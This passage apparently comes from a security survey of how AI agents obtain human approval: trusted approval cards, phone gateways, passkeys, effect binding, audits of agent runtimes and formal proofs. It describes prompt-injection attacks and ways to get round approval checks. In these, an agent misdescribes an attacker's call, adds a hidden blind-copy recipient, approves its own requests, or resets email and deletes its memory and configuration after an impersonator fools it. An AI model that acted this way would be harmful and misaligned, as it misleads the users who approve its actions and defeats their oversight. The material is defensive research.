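Kodathala and colleagues address the problem of multiple recipients with ASU, a gateway that writes an approval card from the tool call and shows it on the user's phone. Each tool has a declared list of arguments and their types, which identifies both the "to" and "bcc" fields of an email as recipients. The gateway rejects any call with an argument that isn't on the list. A tool with no list always needs approval, and the card flags it.

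The card follows six rules:

- Values appear in quotation marks where appropriate and with their types, so that two different actions never produce the same card.
- Unusual or invisible characters appear as visible codes. Long runs of blank characters shrink to a marker with a count, and long values are cut short with a warning and a button to expand them.
- Argument names that the agent chose appear only in their own section with a fixed prefix, so they cannot pass for the card's own headings.
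- Every recipient, account, web address and file path counts as a target. The title lists all of them, and the gateway checks each recipient to see whether it is new.
- A command that contains program code gets a warning.
- The agent's explanation goes in a box that is closed by default and labelled untrusted.

Adapted from an example by Kodathala and colleagues, the card for the report to the boss would look like this:

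| Part of the card | Contents |
|---|---|
| Title | SEND to "boss@example.test", "stranger@example.test" |
| Risk notes | 2 recipients. New recipient: "stranger@example.test" |
| arg.to | "boss@example.test" (recipient) |
| arg.bcc | "stranger@example.test" (recipient) |
| arg.subject | "Weekly report" (text) |
| arg.body | the text of the report (text) |
| Origin | The user's request, according to the agent (not verified) |
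| Agent's explanation (untrusted, may be false) | Sending the report to your boss with the subject "Weekly report". |

The full card also has an expiry time and a digital fingerprint of the call, which ties the approval to that exact email. The second address appears three times, but the agent's explanation still omits it.

This card does not show where the stranger's address came from, but an agent that tracks trust labels could add that information. Including the user's own request would also help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends showing the user's original restriction word for word beside the action that the monitor recorded. The user could then see "my boss" next to two addresses without having to remember exactly what they had asked for.

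Kodathala and colleagues found little of this when they audited ten agent runtimes, the software that executes an agent's actions. They judged from the code and documentation that almost all leave the wording of the request to the developer. Only OpenClaw came with a card that makes invisible characters visible and limits length.

They also found a mismatch in sample code for Google's Agent Payments Protocol. The sample card shows the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, but the user's signature covers the payee's identifier. Two payees could therefore look identical on the card even though the signature distinguishes them.

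These rules work best for tools with clearly defined arguments. For a shell command, the card can show the exact text and warn that it contains code, but the user still has to work out what the code does. A card for a coding agent would also need something like Weng's analyser, with the same tradeoff between missed abuses and needless warnings.

### When the agent lies about the action

Kodathala and colleagues tested their card against an agent that misdescribes its actions. They took 609 cases from AgentDojo, each pairing a user task with an injected task, and replayed the benchmark's own tool calls through the gateway, so no language model chose the actions. When the agent requested the attacker's call, its narration described the call the user expected.

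Simulated approvers then judged the requests. One compared the card with the card that the correct call would have produced, and refused if they differed. Another believed the agent's explanation whenever the card included one. The table shows the proportion of attacks that succeeded:

| What the approver saw | Compares card and task | Believes the narration |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's narration | 0.54 | 0.54 |
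| Only payee and amount, from the real call | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Full card with the agent's explanation | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Full card without the explanation | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The full card cut the attack success rate from 0.54 to 0.03 for the approver who compares. The 95% confidence intervals (0.42 to 0.65 and 0.00 to 0.11) were fairly wide because the pairs came from only 26 injected tasks. The remaining successes were all actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page, so no card could have stopped them.

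Unlike a real person, this approver already knows what the correct card should look like and never overlooks a difference, so Kodathala and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound on what the card can achieve. They also simulated a second approver, who reads the main fields and misses some differences at assumed rates. In a smaller scripted test, a false narration fooled the second approver every time without the card and 10% of the time with it.

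The full card with the agent's explanation gave no protection when the approver believed the explanation. The correct recipient was on the screen, but this approver ignored it and relied on the explanation below. Removing the explanation reduced attack success to 0.05. Even a card with only a payee and amount did better than the full card with an explanation, so for this kind of approver, leaving out the explanation mattered more than adding accurate detail.

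A card that shows only part of the action can hide an attack. When the agent described its actions honestly, the approver who sometimes misses things let through 20% of attacks when the card showed only the payee and amount, compared with 6% with the full card. The short card leaves out an email's subject, text and any extra recipients, so it would hide the blind copy.

The simulation doesn't show whether the explanation should be dropped altogether. The believing approver reads the explanation whenever it is on the card, so the simulation can't measure any benefit from keeping it collapsed by default. Language models that judged the same kinds of card made nearly the same decisions with and without the explanation, but Kodathala and colleagues didn't test people. An honest explanation can also show the user why the agent proposed the action, which the tool call alone often doesn't. If the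 explanation stays, the user should at least be able to decide without opening it.

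## Keeping the answer out of the agent's reach

Even an accurate approval request gives no protection if the agent can cover it with something else or answer it itself. The trusted path in Weng's definition of Consent Integrity is meant to prevent both. It has to show the user that the request came from trusted code and let the software verify that the answer came from the user.

### Older trusted paths

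Operating systems needed a trusted path long before AI agents existed, because a program can imitate a login screen and record the user's password. The secure attention key, which is Ctrl+Alt+Delete on Windows, is a key combination that the operating system handles itself and never passes to ordinary programs. Pressing it brings up the system's own screen, so the user knows it is genuine. This only helps users who remember to press the keys, since an imitation screen won't include a reminder.

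When a program asks for administrator rights, Windows also dims the screen by default and shows an elevation prompt on the secure desktop, a separate desktop where only trusted system processes can run. Programs on the user's normal desktop cannot draw over the prompt or click its buttons. A program could still imitate the dimmed screen and prompt, but clicking the imitation would not grant administrator rights. The imitation could capture a typed password, so administrators can make Windows require Ctrl+Alt+Delete before anyone enters one.

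The hardware wallets described in the previous section also take the user's answer on the device itself, so malware on the computer cannot press the button that confirms a payment.

In each case, the program that asks for permission is separate from the code that collects the answer. Many agent frameworks lack this separation.

### A callback inside the agent's own process

Developers often add approval as a callback, a function that the framework calls before a consequential action. The function asks the user and returns yes or no. It runs in the same process as the rest of the agent and shares its memory and permissions, so any code running in that process can change what the function returns. A model can't do this by writing text alone, but many agents have tools that run code or edit files, and untrusted content can influence how the agent uses them.

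This is why Kodathala and colleagues fail every such callback on independence. Of the ten runtimes they audited, nine have an approval mechanism, and none of those passes. Eight fail by construction, and they failed OpenClaw after reading its code. The verdicts therefore describe how the runtimes are built and don't measure how often an attack would work. For example, an agent that can only look up calendar entries may have no practical way to reach its callback.

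The settings that control approval need the same protection as the callback. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, lists attacks on coding agents in which settings files in a code repository bypassed the agent's trust prompts. He attributes these attacks to controls that ran inside the agent, where content from the repository could disable them. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific workflows whose agents may edit the user's workflow and data files freely, but in the normal approval mode must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. Without this rule, an agent could edit its own configuration and change what it is allowed to do.

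Ganesan proposes a stricter separation, in which a program with different system privileges from the agent holds the keys and decides whether to sign each request. He has not yet built a full version.

### Where agents collect approval today

The table compares five common places to ask. It assumes that the request itself is accurate.

| Where the user answers | Who can write there | Who can answer | What must be uncompromised |
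|---|---|---|---|
| A "yes" in the chat | the agent and everyone in the conversation | anyone who can post there | the agent, the chat service and every account in the conversation |
| A terminal prompt | the agent's program and the commands it runs | the person at the keyboard, and software that can send input to the terminal | the agent's program and the user's account on that machine |
| A dialog drawn by the host application | the host application | the user, and software that can control the mouse or keyboard | the host application and the operating system |
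| The browser's own frame | the browser, but not the web page | the user, and software that can control the browser itself | the browser and the operating system |
| A page on the user's phone | the server that produces the page | anyone who can unlock the registered phone | that server, the phone and the enrolment process |

Only the phone page still works if an attacker controls the whole machine that the agent runs on.

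A "yes" in the chat is also weak because it usually reaches the model as ordinary text, and the model has to work out what it refers to. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a framework for personal agents that keeps permission separate from conversation. When the user answers a permission request, the software either resumes the tool call or tells the agent that the user refused. When the user answers a question from the agent, the software returns the answer to the agent as if it were a tool result. If a developer used these questions for approvals, the model would have to decide whether the user had agreed.

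Coding agents commonly ask for approval through terminal prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey by Wang and colleagues, reports that most of the 15 production systems that ask for approval do so for single commands or calls, as Claude Code does for shell commands. A terminal displays text from several programs in one stream and doesn't reliably show which program wrote which line, so the user has to trust everything that can print there.

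A dialog drawn by the host application avoids this problem, but it is still an ordinary window. Some agents operate the whole desktop with the mouse and keyboard, and they could click "approve" themselves unless the host application prevents it, as the Windows secure desktop does for elevation prompts.

Placing the approval card in the browser's own frame protects it from a hostile web page. In the threat model of Irshad and colleagues, the attacker can write anything on the page but cannot change the browser, the agent's code or the operating system. In their prototype, a separate Python program drives the browser through a debugging interface. Developers who copy this arrangement need to make sure that the interface can reach only web pages, not the frame that holds the card.

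Kodathala and colleagues' gateway sends its approval page directly to the user's phone. The agent receives only an identifier for the pending request, without the text of the card or anything it could use as an answer. The gateway rejects the agent's own credentials on the approval pages. The page prevents other sites from embedding it and never rebuilds a card while the user is looking at it.

### A familiar name is not proof of identity

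Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested what happens when an agent has to judge for itself who is speaking. They gave six agents access to email, a shell and the chat service Discord for two weeks, and 20 researchers tried to make them fail. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it.

The destructive reset mentioned earlier began when a non-owner asked an agent to delete an email containing her secret. After she confirmed twice, the agent reset its email account. This removed the agent's access but left the email on the provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall the mail software. The second confirmation added no protection because it came from the same person as the first.

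In another case, a researcher changed their display name to match the owner's. In the channel where they had been talking, the agent saw that the researcher's permanent account ID hadn't changed and refused their requests. In a new private conversation, without the earlier exchange, it accepted the researcher as the owner. It then deleted its memory and configuration files and gave the researcher administrative access. The agent could check the account ID, but nothing made it do so every time.

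Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's standing instructions. The model would still have to do the checking, so it would be safer for ordinary code to compare the sender's ID with the owner's before a message reaches the model.

In the last of these cases, a researcher emailed two agents from his own address, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents rightly rejected the email, but they checked it by asking whoever was using the Discord account to confirm they were the real owner. An impostor would have said yes. The agents also treated each other's agreement as confirmation, although both relied on the same account. When the researcher offered other proof of identity, they refused to consider it, so an owner who really had lost the account would have had no way to regain control.

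These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The agents were early prototypes with no restrictions on which tools they could use, so a more restricted product might have prevented some of the damage.

### Checking the sender in software

Claude Code has an experimental feature called channels that lets users talk to a running session through Telegram, Discord or iMessage. A channel can also forward approval requests so the user can answer them from a phone. Anthropic warns that anyone who can reply through the channel can approve or deny the agent's actions. Each approved channel plugin therefore keeps a list of permitted sender IDs and drops messages from everyone else. This check doesn't depend on the model or on a display name.

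To join the list on Telegram or Discord, a user messages the bot and receives a pairing code. Someone must then approve the code in the Claude Code session, so a stranger who requests one cannot complete the pairing alone.

Even with the list, an answer sent from the phone still passes through the agent's computer. According to Anthropic's *Channels reference*, the program that connects Claude Code to the chat service runs on the same machine as Claude Code. An attacker who controlled that machine could presumably tamper with the answer before it reached Claude Code, and one who took over the user's chat account could send an approval from a permitted ID.

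### Passkeys and the first enrolment

A passkey provides stronger evidence of who answered. It is a pair of cryptographic keys that a device creates for one website or service. The private key stays in the user's device or password manager, and the service keeps the public key. To log in:

1. The service sends a fresh random value, called a challenge.
2. The user unlocks the passkey, for example with a fingerprint or a PIN.
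3. The device signs the challenge with the private key.
4. The service checks the signature with the public key.

The browser identifies the requesting site to the device. As Ganesan explains, this protects users from phishing because a passkey for one site won't work on another, however similar the two look. For agent approvals, the gateway takes the place of the site, and the signature also covers the action, as described in the next section.

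A passkey shows that someone could unlock it, which helps only if the agent can't unlock it too. Kodathala and colleagues point out that a passkey on the agent's own machine is not independent of the agent. Many passkeys synchronise between a user's devices, so one created on a phone may end up on the laptop where the agent runs. Ganesan recommends that approvers use passkeys that cannot leave the device they were created on.

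When a user's first passkey is registered, the gateway has no earlier key with which to check who is registering it. If the gateway accepted the first passkey that anyone offered for a user, a compromised agent could register its own and approve its own actions with valid signatures, without the user ever seeing a request.

Kodathala and colleagues prevent this attack by requiring a one-time token, delivered outside the agent's reach, to register a user's first passkey. They checked the design with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. Tamarin found the attack when they removed the assumption that only the holder of the user's device could register the first passkey.

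The token needs as much protection as the approvals that depend on it. An emailed link would be unsafe if the agent can read the user's mail, but an administrator could hand over the token in person. Registering a new phone after losing one needs the same protection, because an easy recovery process would give an attacker another chance to register a key.

### What a second device adds

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues reported that moving the approval to a phone made no measurable difference to security in their tests. They compared their phone design with a version that showed the same trusted card on the agent's own computer, without a signature. The scripted tests paired each of 28 attack scenarios with each of five simulated approvers, for a total of 140 cells. The two versions had the same attack success rate in 137 of these cells and in every AgentDojo cell.

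The other three cells all came from one scenario, in which the agent tries to apply a standing grant to a new recipient. The difference came from the "allow similar" option, which creates a standing grant, and not from the phone itself. Only the phone version had this option. With it, attacks on an approver who sometimes misses details fell from 20% to 0%, because the grant did not cover the new recipient. But attacks on an approver who often approves without reading rose from 30% to 70%, because a careless approval could also authorise later actions.

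The tests could not have shown the main benefit of a second device, which is protection when an attacker controls the display of the agent's computer. The simulated attacker controlled the agent but never that display, so the card on the computer was as trustworthy as the one on the phone. The result supports using a well-protected dialog on the agent's computer only if that computer is secure.

Ganesan cites a 2025 attack on developers in which malicious versions of the Nx software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines. A coding agent may install packages as part of its normal work, and installing a malicious one could give an attacker control of more than the agent. Malware with enough access to the computer could alter a card on its screen or answer the request itself. It couldn't do either on an uncompromised phone that receives the card directly from a separate gateway.

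The phone design also leaves a signed record that anyone with the user's public key can check later, for example after a disputed payment. The record proves that the user's passkey signed the approval, but not what the user saw, because the passkey doesn't display what it signs. If the gateway served a dishonest page, the user could read one card while the phone signed the approval for another, so Kodathala and colleagues have to trust the gateway as well as the phone.

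Kodathala and colleagues conclude that a second device is worth using when the agent's computer may be compromised or when someone may later need proof of the approval. The device doesn't have to be a phone. If the agent runs on a cloud server, the user's laptop is a separate machine and can show the request, as long as the agent has no access to the laptop. Kodathala and colleagues did not test whether people read a request more carefully on a separate device.

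## Tying an approval to the one action that runs

Even when the right person approves a request, the software may then run something that person never saw. Effect binding prevents this by tying the approval to one exact action. European law already requires a version of it for online payments.

### Dynamic linking in European payments

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers how banks and other payment providers check that a payer is genuine. The payer needs at least two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a phone. The check produces an authentication code, which the provider may accept only once. For remote payments, the regulation adds requirements that it calls dynamic linking:

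- The provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code must be specific to that amount and payee.
- The provider must check that the code it accepts matches the amount and payee to which the payer agreed.
- Any change to the amount or the payee must make the code invalid.

The provider must also protect the details on the payer's screen from tampering. If the payer approves a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the listed payees.

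The law doesn't require a particular technology. The European Commission mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible methods, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the payer's device doesn't have to compute the code. The EU is now replacing the directive behind the regulation. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament plans to vote on 14 December 2026, and most of the new provisions would not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

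An amount and a payee are enough to identify most payments, but not most other agent actions. If an approval to send an email covered only the main recipient, it would still be valid after someone added a blind-copy recipient. An approval therefore has to cover every argument of the agent's tool call.

### From a tool call to a signed approval

ASU, the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, does this in five steps:

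1. The gateway rewrites the tool call in a canonical form, so that the same action always produces the same text.
2. It computes a hash of the text and stores the call. The agent receives only an identifier for the pending approval.
3. The user reads the approval card on their phone, and the phone signs a challenge that includes the hash.
4. The gateway checks the signature, and checks that the approval is unexpired and unused.
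5. When the agent returns with the identifier, the gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored call.

The canonical form is needed because software can write the same call in several ways, for example with the arguments in a different order. ASU uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), a published standard that fixes details such as the order of fields. Before applying it, the gateway standardizes the values themselves, for example by making file paths absolute and converting email addresses to lower case. The result is the complete description of the action, Δ, which also records the user, the session and an expiry time.

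Canonical form matters most when an approval passes through several systems. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping through agents, requires JCS for signed payment approvals but not for ordinary requests, because the recipient checks those immediately, over the same connection and in their original bytes.

The hash is

*h* = H(JCS(Δ))

where H is SHA-256, a function that turns text of any length into 256 bits. A small change to the text produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. The challenge for the phone to sign is

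*c* = H(JCS({tag, *h*, *id*, *n*, *g*}))

Here the tag identifies the version of the protocol, *id* is the approval's identifier, and *n* is a nonce, a random value used only once. The last field, *g*, is the hash of a standing grant if the user creates one, and is otherwise empty. The gateway keeps the fields separate because joining them would make an identifier of 12 followed by a nonce of 34 look the same as an identifier of 123 followed by a nonce of 4.

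The identifier alone would not be enough. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, notes that the agent chooses the names of its own calls, so a record that someone approved a call name doesn't show what they approved. PCM's checker traces the approval back to the original decision and compares the tool and its arguments, also in JCS form. If it cannot access the arguments, it reports the approval as unproven.

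### A payment of 10 that becomes 10,000

Suppose the agent asks to pay a supplier 10 euros. The gateway stores the payment, and the user approves it on their phone. The table shows what happens next, depending on what the agent sends. The hashes are invented and shortened; a real one has 64 hexadecimal digits.

| What the agent sends after the approval | Hash of the call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The identifier alone | 5c1e… (stored) | The gateway pays 10 euros |
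| The identifier and a payment of 10,000 euros | e83b… | The hashes differ, so the gateway refuses and pays nothing |
| The identifier again, after the payment | 5c1e… (stored) | The approval is used up, so the gateway pays nothing more |
| A new request to pay 10,000 euros | e83b… | The request needs its own approval |

Kodathala and colleagues tested three ways of misusing an approval: changing the arguments, using the approval twice, and redirecting a file link so that an approved path leads to a different file. When one approval covered a whole session, all three worked in every trial. None worked against ASU. One-time codes didn't prevent changed arguments or redirected links. These results follow almost directly from the designs, so they mainly confirm that the gateway works as intended.

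The gateway itself adds little delay. On a laptop, it typically took 3.5 milliseconds to process a call that needed approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the signature, not counting network delays or the time the user spent deciding.

### When circumstances change after the approval

A hash fixes the text of the call but not the things the call refers to. A user might approve publishing a document that someone then edits, or sending an email to a mailing list that then gains a member. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend rechecking such conditions just before the action runs. In the slides' example, the software confirms that the file's contents, the code version and the recipients are the ones the person reviewed. If anything has changed, it stops and prepares a new request.

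*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guardrail that builds this check into the approval. The user's confirmation covers both the exact call and a revision number for the data behind the decision, so a relevant change to the data invalidates the confirmation. This is safer, but users may have to approve the same action repeatedly if the data changes often.

Making sure an approval is used only once is also hard. If a payment service doesn't respond, the agent's software can't tell whether the payment went through, and trying again might pay twice. *LEANGUARD*'s software records a reservation before it runs the tool, which prevents a second attempt while the outcome is unknown. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing agent permissions, uses up the approval even when the tool fails, so the user has to approve the action again even after a harmless failure. It includes a proof that each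 approval leads to at most one call.

The deployed version of *Agenra*'s software compares the full calls, so it doesn't need a hash. A hash is useful mainly when a device has to sign the approval, or when someone without access to the stored call needs to check it later.

### Microsoft's ADR 0030

Microsoft describes its Agent Governance Toolkit as an open-source project that enforces policies on agents' tool calls. ADR 0030, a design document the project accepted in June 2026, specifies how approvals work. The software hashes the whole action, checks the hash again before the action runs, and uses up the approval at that point. If a check fails, the action doesn't run.

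Kodathala and colleagues considered this the strongest of the outside designs they tested. Changing the arguments after approval caused an error, and so did adding a field. A language model's output could not count as human approval.

ADR 0030 leaves the host application to display the request and provide the place where the approver answers. It neither requires the approver to sign anything nor limits the number of requests, and the software accepted 50 pending ones in the test. A smaller problem is that it writes decimal numbers in Python's format instead of the JCS format, so three of five sample numbers would produce a different hash in a checker written in another language. This could block a legitimate action but would not let a changed one through.

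### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is now continuing its standardisation. AP2 records the user's consent in signed documents called mandates. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user must see and approve these on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on deterministic code with no language model involved. When the user is present, a purchase works like this:

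1. The merchant signs the final checkout, which lists the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts a checkout mandate for the merchant and a payment mandate for the companies that handle the payment. The hash of the signed checkout links the two.
3. The trusted surface displays the mandates, and signs them once the user has authenticated and agreed.
4. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, verifies the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
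5. The merchant checks that the hash matches the checkout it created. Its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to the same checkout.

If the price rose from 10 to 10,000 after the user agreed, the new checkout would have a different hash and the signed mandates would no longer match.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also allows the agent's provider to sign in place of the user, with its own key, after the user consents. The mandate then shows only that the provider vouches for the user's consent, which would be weak evidence in a dispute between the provider and the user.

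The user can also let the agent shop alone by approving an open mandate, which sets conditions such as the permitted merchants, acceptable items and a budget. The agent later signs the mandate for the specific purchase, and the merchant and the payment companies check it against those conditions. For example, an open mandate for socks and one pair of shoes, either red or blue, doesn't allow the agent to buy both the red pair and the blue pair.

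The weak point of open mandates is that they can be reused. AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as is practical, but an expiry time is optional. It also forbids the agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. That rule relies on the agent to obey it, although AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. Kodathala and colleagues found that a budget limits total spending only if the integrator's software records earlier payments and adds them up. Without that record, two payments that each fit the budget both pass, even if their total exceeds it.

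### What each design leaves to the integrator

ASU covers more of the approval process but needs more infrastructure. The integrator has to run the gateway on a separate machine, declare the arguments of every tool and make sure no consequential action can bypass the gateway. If the gateway can't run an action itself, it can issue a short-lived token that contains the hash. The service that performs the action then has to check the token and accept it only once.

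| Design | What the approval covers | What the integrator must provide |
|---|---|---|
| ADR 0030 | the whole action | the display, a protected place to answer, limits on requests |
| AP2 | one checkout and its payment, or the conditions for a later purchase | the trusted surface, a record of what the agent has already spent |
| ASU | every argument, the user, the session and any standing grant | the separate gateway, a list of arguments for each tool, no route around the gateway |

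AP2, like ASU, produces signed records that outsiders can check. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) proposes a common format for such records across operators' systems. It is an individual's submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an adopted standard.

### An audit of ten agent runtimes

Many developers use the approval feature built into their agent runtime. In the audit of ten runtimes mentioned earlier, reported in October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues also tested how well these features tie an approval to the one action that runs. They wrote a test program for each of nine runtimes and ran it with a scripted stand-in for the model. For the tenth, OpenClaw, they reviewed the released code without running it. CrewAI and AutoGen each have two relevant features, so the results table has twelve rows.

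Each runtime's grade for binding depended on who could change an action after its approval. A runtime failed if anyone able to resume the paused run could change the action. It got a partial mark if only someone able to write to its stored state could change it, and passed if even that person couldn't. Edits by the approver didn't count, because an approver may legitimately correct a call before allowing it.

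An asterisk marks a judgment from code or documentation.

| Runtime and version | Binding | Single use | Limits on requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | pass | partial | fail |
| LangGraph 1.2.15 | fail | partial | fail |
| Google ADK 2.12.0 | partial | partial | fail |
| Agno 3.1.3 | fail | partial | fail |
| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | fail | partial | fail |
| CrewAI 1.15.27, general human input | not applicable* | not applicable* | fail* |
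| CrewAI 1.15.27, check before a tool call | fail (low severity) | pass | not tested |
| AutoGen 0.7.5, general human input | not applicable* | not applicable* | fail |
| AutoGen 0.7.5, approval of code | pass | pass | not tested |
| MCP Python SDK 2.3.0 | pass | not applicable* | fail |
| OpenClaw 2026.10.3 | partial* | partial* | partial* |
| smolagents 1.26.0 | no approval feature | no approval feature | no approval feature |

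The tests could measure binding in eight rows, of which three passed, one partly passed and four failed. OpenAI's toolkit rejects a resumed run whose arguments have changed, and AutoGen runs exactly the code that the approver saw. LangGraph and Agno run whatever arguments are in the saved conversation when the run resumes. Pydantic AI takes the arguments from a message history that the caller supplies, which is risky because, as explained earlier, histories can be forged. In CrewAI, the developer's own code can change a call after an earlier part of that code has approved it.

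An attacker can't exploit most of these gaps with a hostile email alone, because they also need access to the resume function, the saved state or the message history. The danger is greatest where outsiders or the agent's own tools can reach one of these.

Runtimes received partial marks for single use because they record in the run's saved state that an approval has been used. If someone restores an earlier copy of that state and resumes the run, the action can run twice. A nonce stored outside that state would prevent this.

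None of the seven rows measured for request limits had one. In five runtimes, one model turn produced 20 pending approvals. By default, ASU allows one pending request per session and three per user, and locks the requester out after three refusals.

In these counts, Kodathala and colleagues omit 32 judgments that appear in the full audit, including every verdict on how the runtimes display requests and whether they produce signed records. They wrote test procedures for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor but didn't run the tests, so the audit doesn't cover those tools.

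The results apply only to the listed versions, so developers should check the release notes and repeat the relevant test on the version they use. For example, Arun Kumar's *Loopjacking* (2026) reported that someone could change an approved action in Agno versions up to 3.0.9, and Kodathala and colleagues later found the same problem in 3.0.10 and 3.1.3. But version 3.1.3 had fixed a related fault that let the same approved call run twice without anyone restoring an earlier state.

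A product can also have effect binding but not apply it everywhere. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record in the documentation of a web content management system, describes software that checked a hash of the reviewed action on one approval screen but not on another. The software could also run an approved action after failing to record who approved it.

### What the Tamarin proofs establish

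Tests cover only the attacks that someone thought to try. Kodathala and colleagues therefore also modelled ASU in Tamarin, the protocol checker mentioned in the previous section. In the model, the agent chooses every call, sees every signature and everything the gateway sends back, and can send the gateway any message, over an unlimited number of sessions. Tamarin then tries to prove or refute statements called lemmas. The main ones are:

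- Effect binding: if an action runs under an approval, the user approved that action beforehand.
- Signature binding: if an action runs, the user's device signed its hash for that approval.
- Single use: an approval leads to at most one action.
- Agent independence: the gateway marks an action as approved only if the user approved it.
- Non-repudiation: if a signed record passes verification with the user's public key, the user's device signed exactly that hash, approval identifier and grant.
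- Grant scope: a standing grant allows only the tool and recipient that the user approved, up to the approved amount.

All 53 lemmas came out as expected, but only some of them are guarantees about ASU. Some confirm only that legitimate actions can run, which needs checking because a gateway that never did anything would satisfy every safety condition. Others concern deliberately weakened designs, for which the expected result was an attack. For example, when Kodathala and colleagues removed the step that marks an approval as used, only the single-use property failed.

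The proofs also depend on three hypotheses. Kodathala and colleagues dropped them one at a time to check that each was necessary, and Tamarin found an attack in every case.

| Hypothesis | Attack without it | Lemmas that fail |
|---|---|---|
| H1: The user decides from the trusted part of the card, not from the agent's explanation | The explanation describes a payment of 5 to Alice, but the call pays 500 to an attacker | effect binding, agent independence |
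| H2: Only the holder of the user's device can register the first passkey | The agent registers its own passkey and approves its own calls | effect binding, signature binding, non-repudiation, grant scope |
| H3: The approval page shows the card that matches the challenge | The user reads one card while the device signs the approval for another | effect binding, and proof that the user consented |

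Signature binding and non-repudiation still hold without H1 or H3, and single use needs none of the three hypotheses.

The proofs apply to a simplified model of the protocol, not to the gateway's roughly 5,600 lines of Python. The model assumes no two actions share a hash or a card. It omits expiry times and any free text that a grant leaves open. H1 is the hardest of the three hypotheses to guarantee because it depends on how people behave.

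### Standing grants

A standing grant allows later actions within stated limits without asking again. European payment law permits something similar in three cases:

| Exemption | When the payer must authenticate | What can vary afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted payees | when adding a payee to the list or changing the list | the amount |
| Recurring payments | when setting up or changing the series, and for its first payment | neither the amount nor the payee |
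| Payments of up to 30 euros | once they total more than 100 euros or number more than five, depending on which limit applies | the payee, and the amount up to 30 euros |

In ASU, the user creates a grant by ticking "allow similar" on the approval card. The gateway writes the grant from the approved call, so the agent can't choose its terms, and the phone signs a challenge that includes the grant's hash. Amounts may vary up to a cap and free text up to a maximum length, but every other argument, including recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses, must keep its approved value. A grant covers only one tool and one session, and has an expiry time, a maximum number of uses and a cap on the total.

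If the user allowed similar payments after approving the 10 euros, the agent could pay the same supplier again within the limits of that permission. A payment of 10,000 euros would exceed the cap, and the permission would not cover a payment to anyone else.

OpenClaw's "allow always" option is similarly restricted to one exact command, with its arguments, in one working folder. However, OpenClaw compares the arguments directly instead of using a signed hash.

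A mistake does more harm when it creates a grant. Suppose the user overlooks the blind copy and ticks "allow similar" while approving the report. The grant now includes the stranger's address as an approved recipient. Because the subject and body are free text, the agent could send other confidential material to the same two addresses without asking the user again, within the grant's limits on length and number of uses. If the user had approved only the one email, the next one would have produced a new card and another chance to notice the address.

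This is why the careless approver in the previous section let more attacks through when "allow similar" was available. The measured size of that increase is unreliable, because Kodathala and colleagues programmed this approver to approve without reading 30% of the time and ran only 20 trials for each figure.

A designer could reduce the risk by asking about the grant separately, after the user has approved the single action, and by listing on that second card everything the grant would leave open. We don't yet know whether grants save enough requests to justify the risk. In a simulation based on AgentDojo, they made no difference, because none of the benchmark's user tasks repeats a similar action.

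## Harmful results built from steps that each look harmless

Effect binding ensures that the action the user approved is the one that runs, but the harm may lie in what the agent did earlier. In the main example of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, an agent reconciles supplier invoices for a user who wants an outside auditor to receive "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor.

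That request is accurate. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. An approval card built from the tool call would show the correct address and attachment, so the user would have little reason to refuse.

The paper calls this a cumulative violation, meaning a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the action to earlier steps. The blind copy described in earlier sections is a local violation, because the stranger's address appears in the call itself.

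### Why a check on one action isn't enough

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, prove that some rules need a memory. In their example, an agent is diagnosing a failed software release. It may select an unreviewed version of the program, record a review, and direct real users to the selected version. It must not direct users to code that nobody has reviewed. Two possible runs are:

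safe: select unreviewed version → record review → direct users to it

unsafe: select unreviewed version → direct users to it

The last step is the same in the safe run and the unsafe run, so a rule that checks only the current action will either allow the unsafe run or block the safe one. A user who sees only the last step has the same problem.

Harmless pieces of information can also become sensitive when an agent combines them. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents that supply the numbers 12 and 34, which a third joins into the access code 1234. In a test with 480 prohibited actions, checking each fragment separately let 413 through, while checking the combined fragments stopped them all. Both checks allowed 459 of 480 authorised actions. The fragments were artificial, so the test shows that the problem exists but doesn't measure how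 common it is. When language models wrote the messages, another model reassembled the prohibited information in only 3 of 60 cases.

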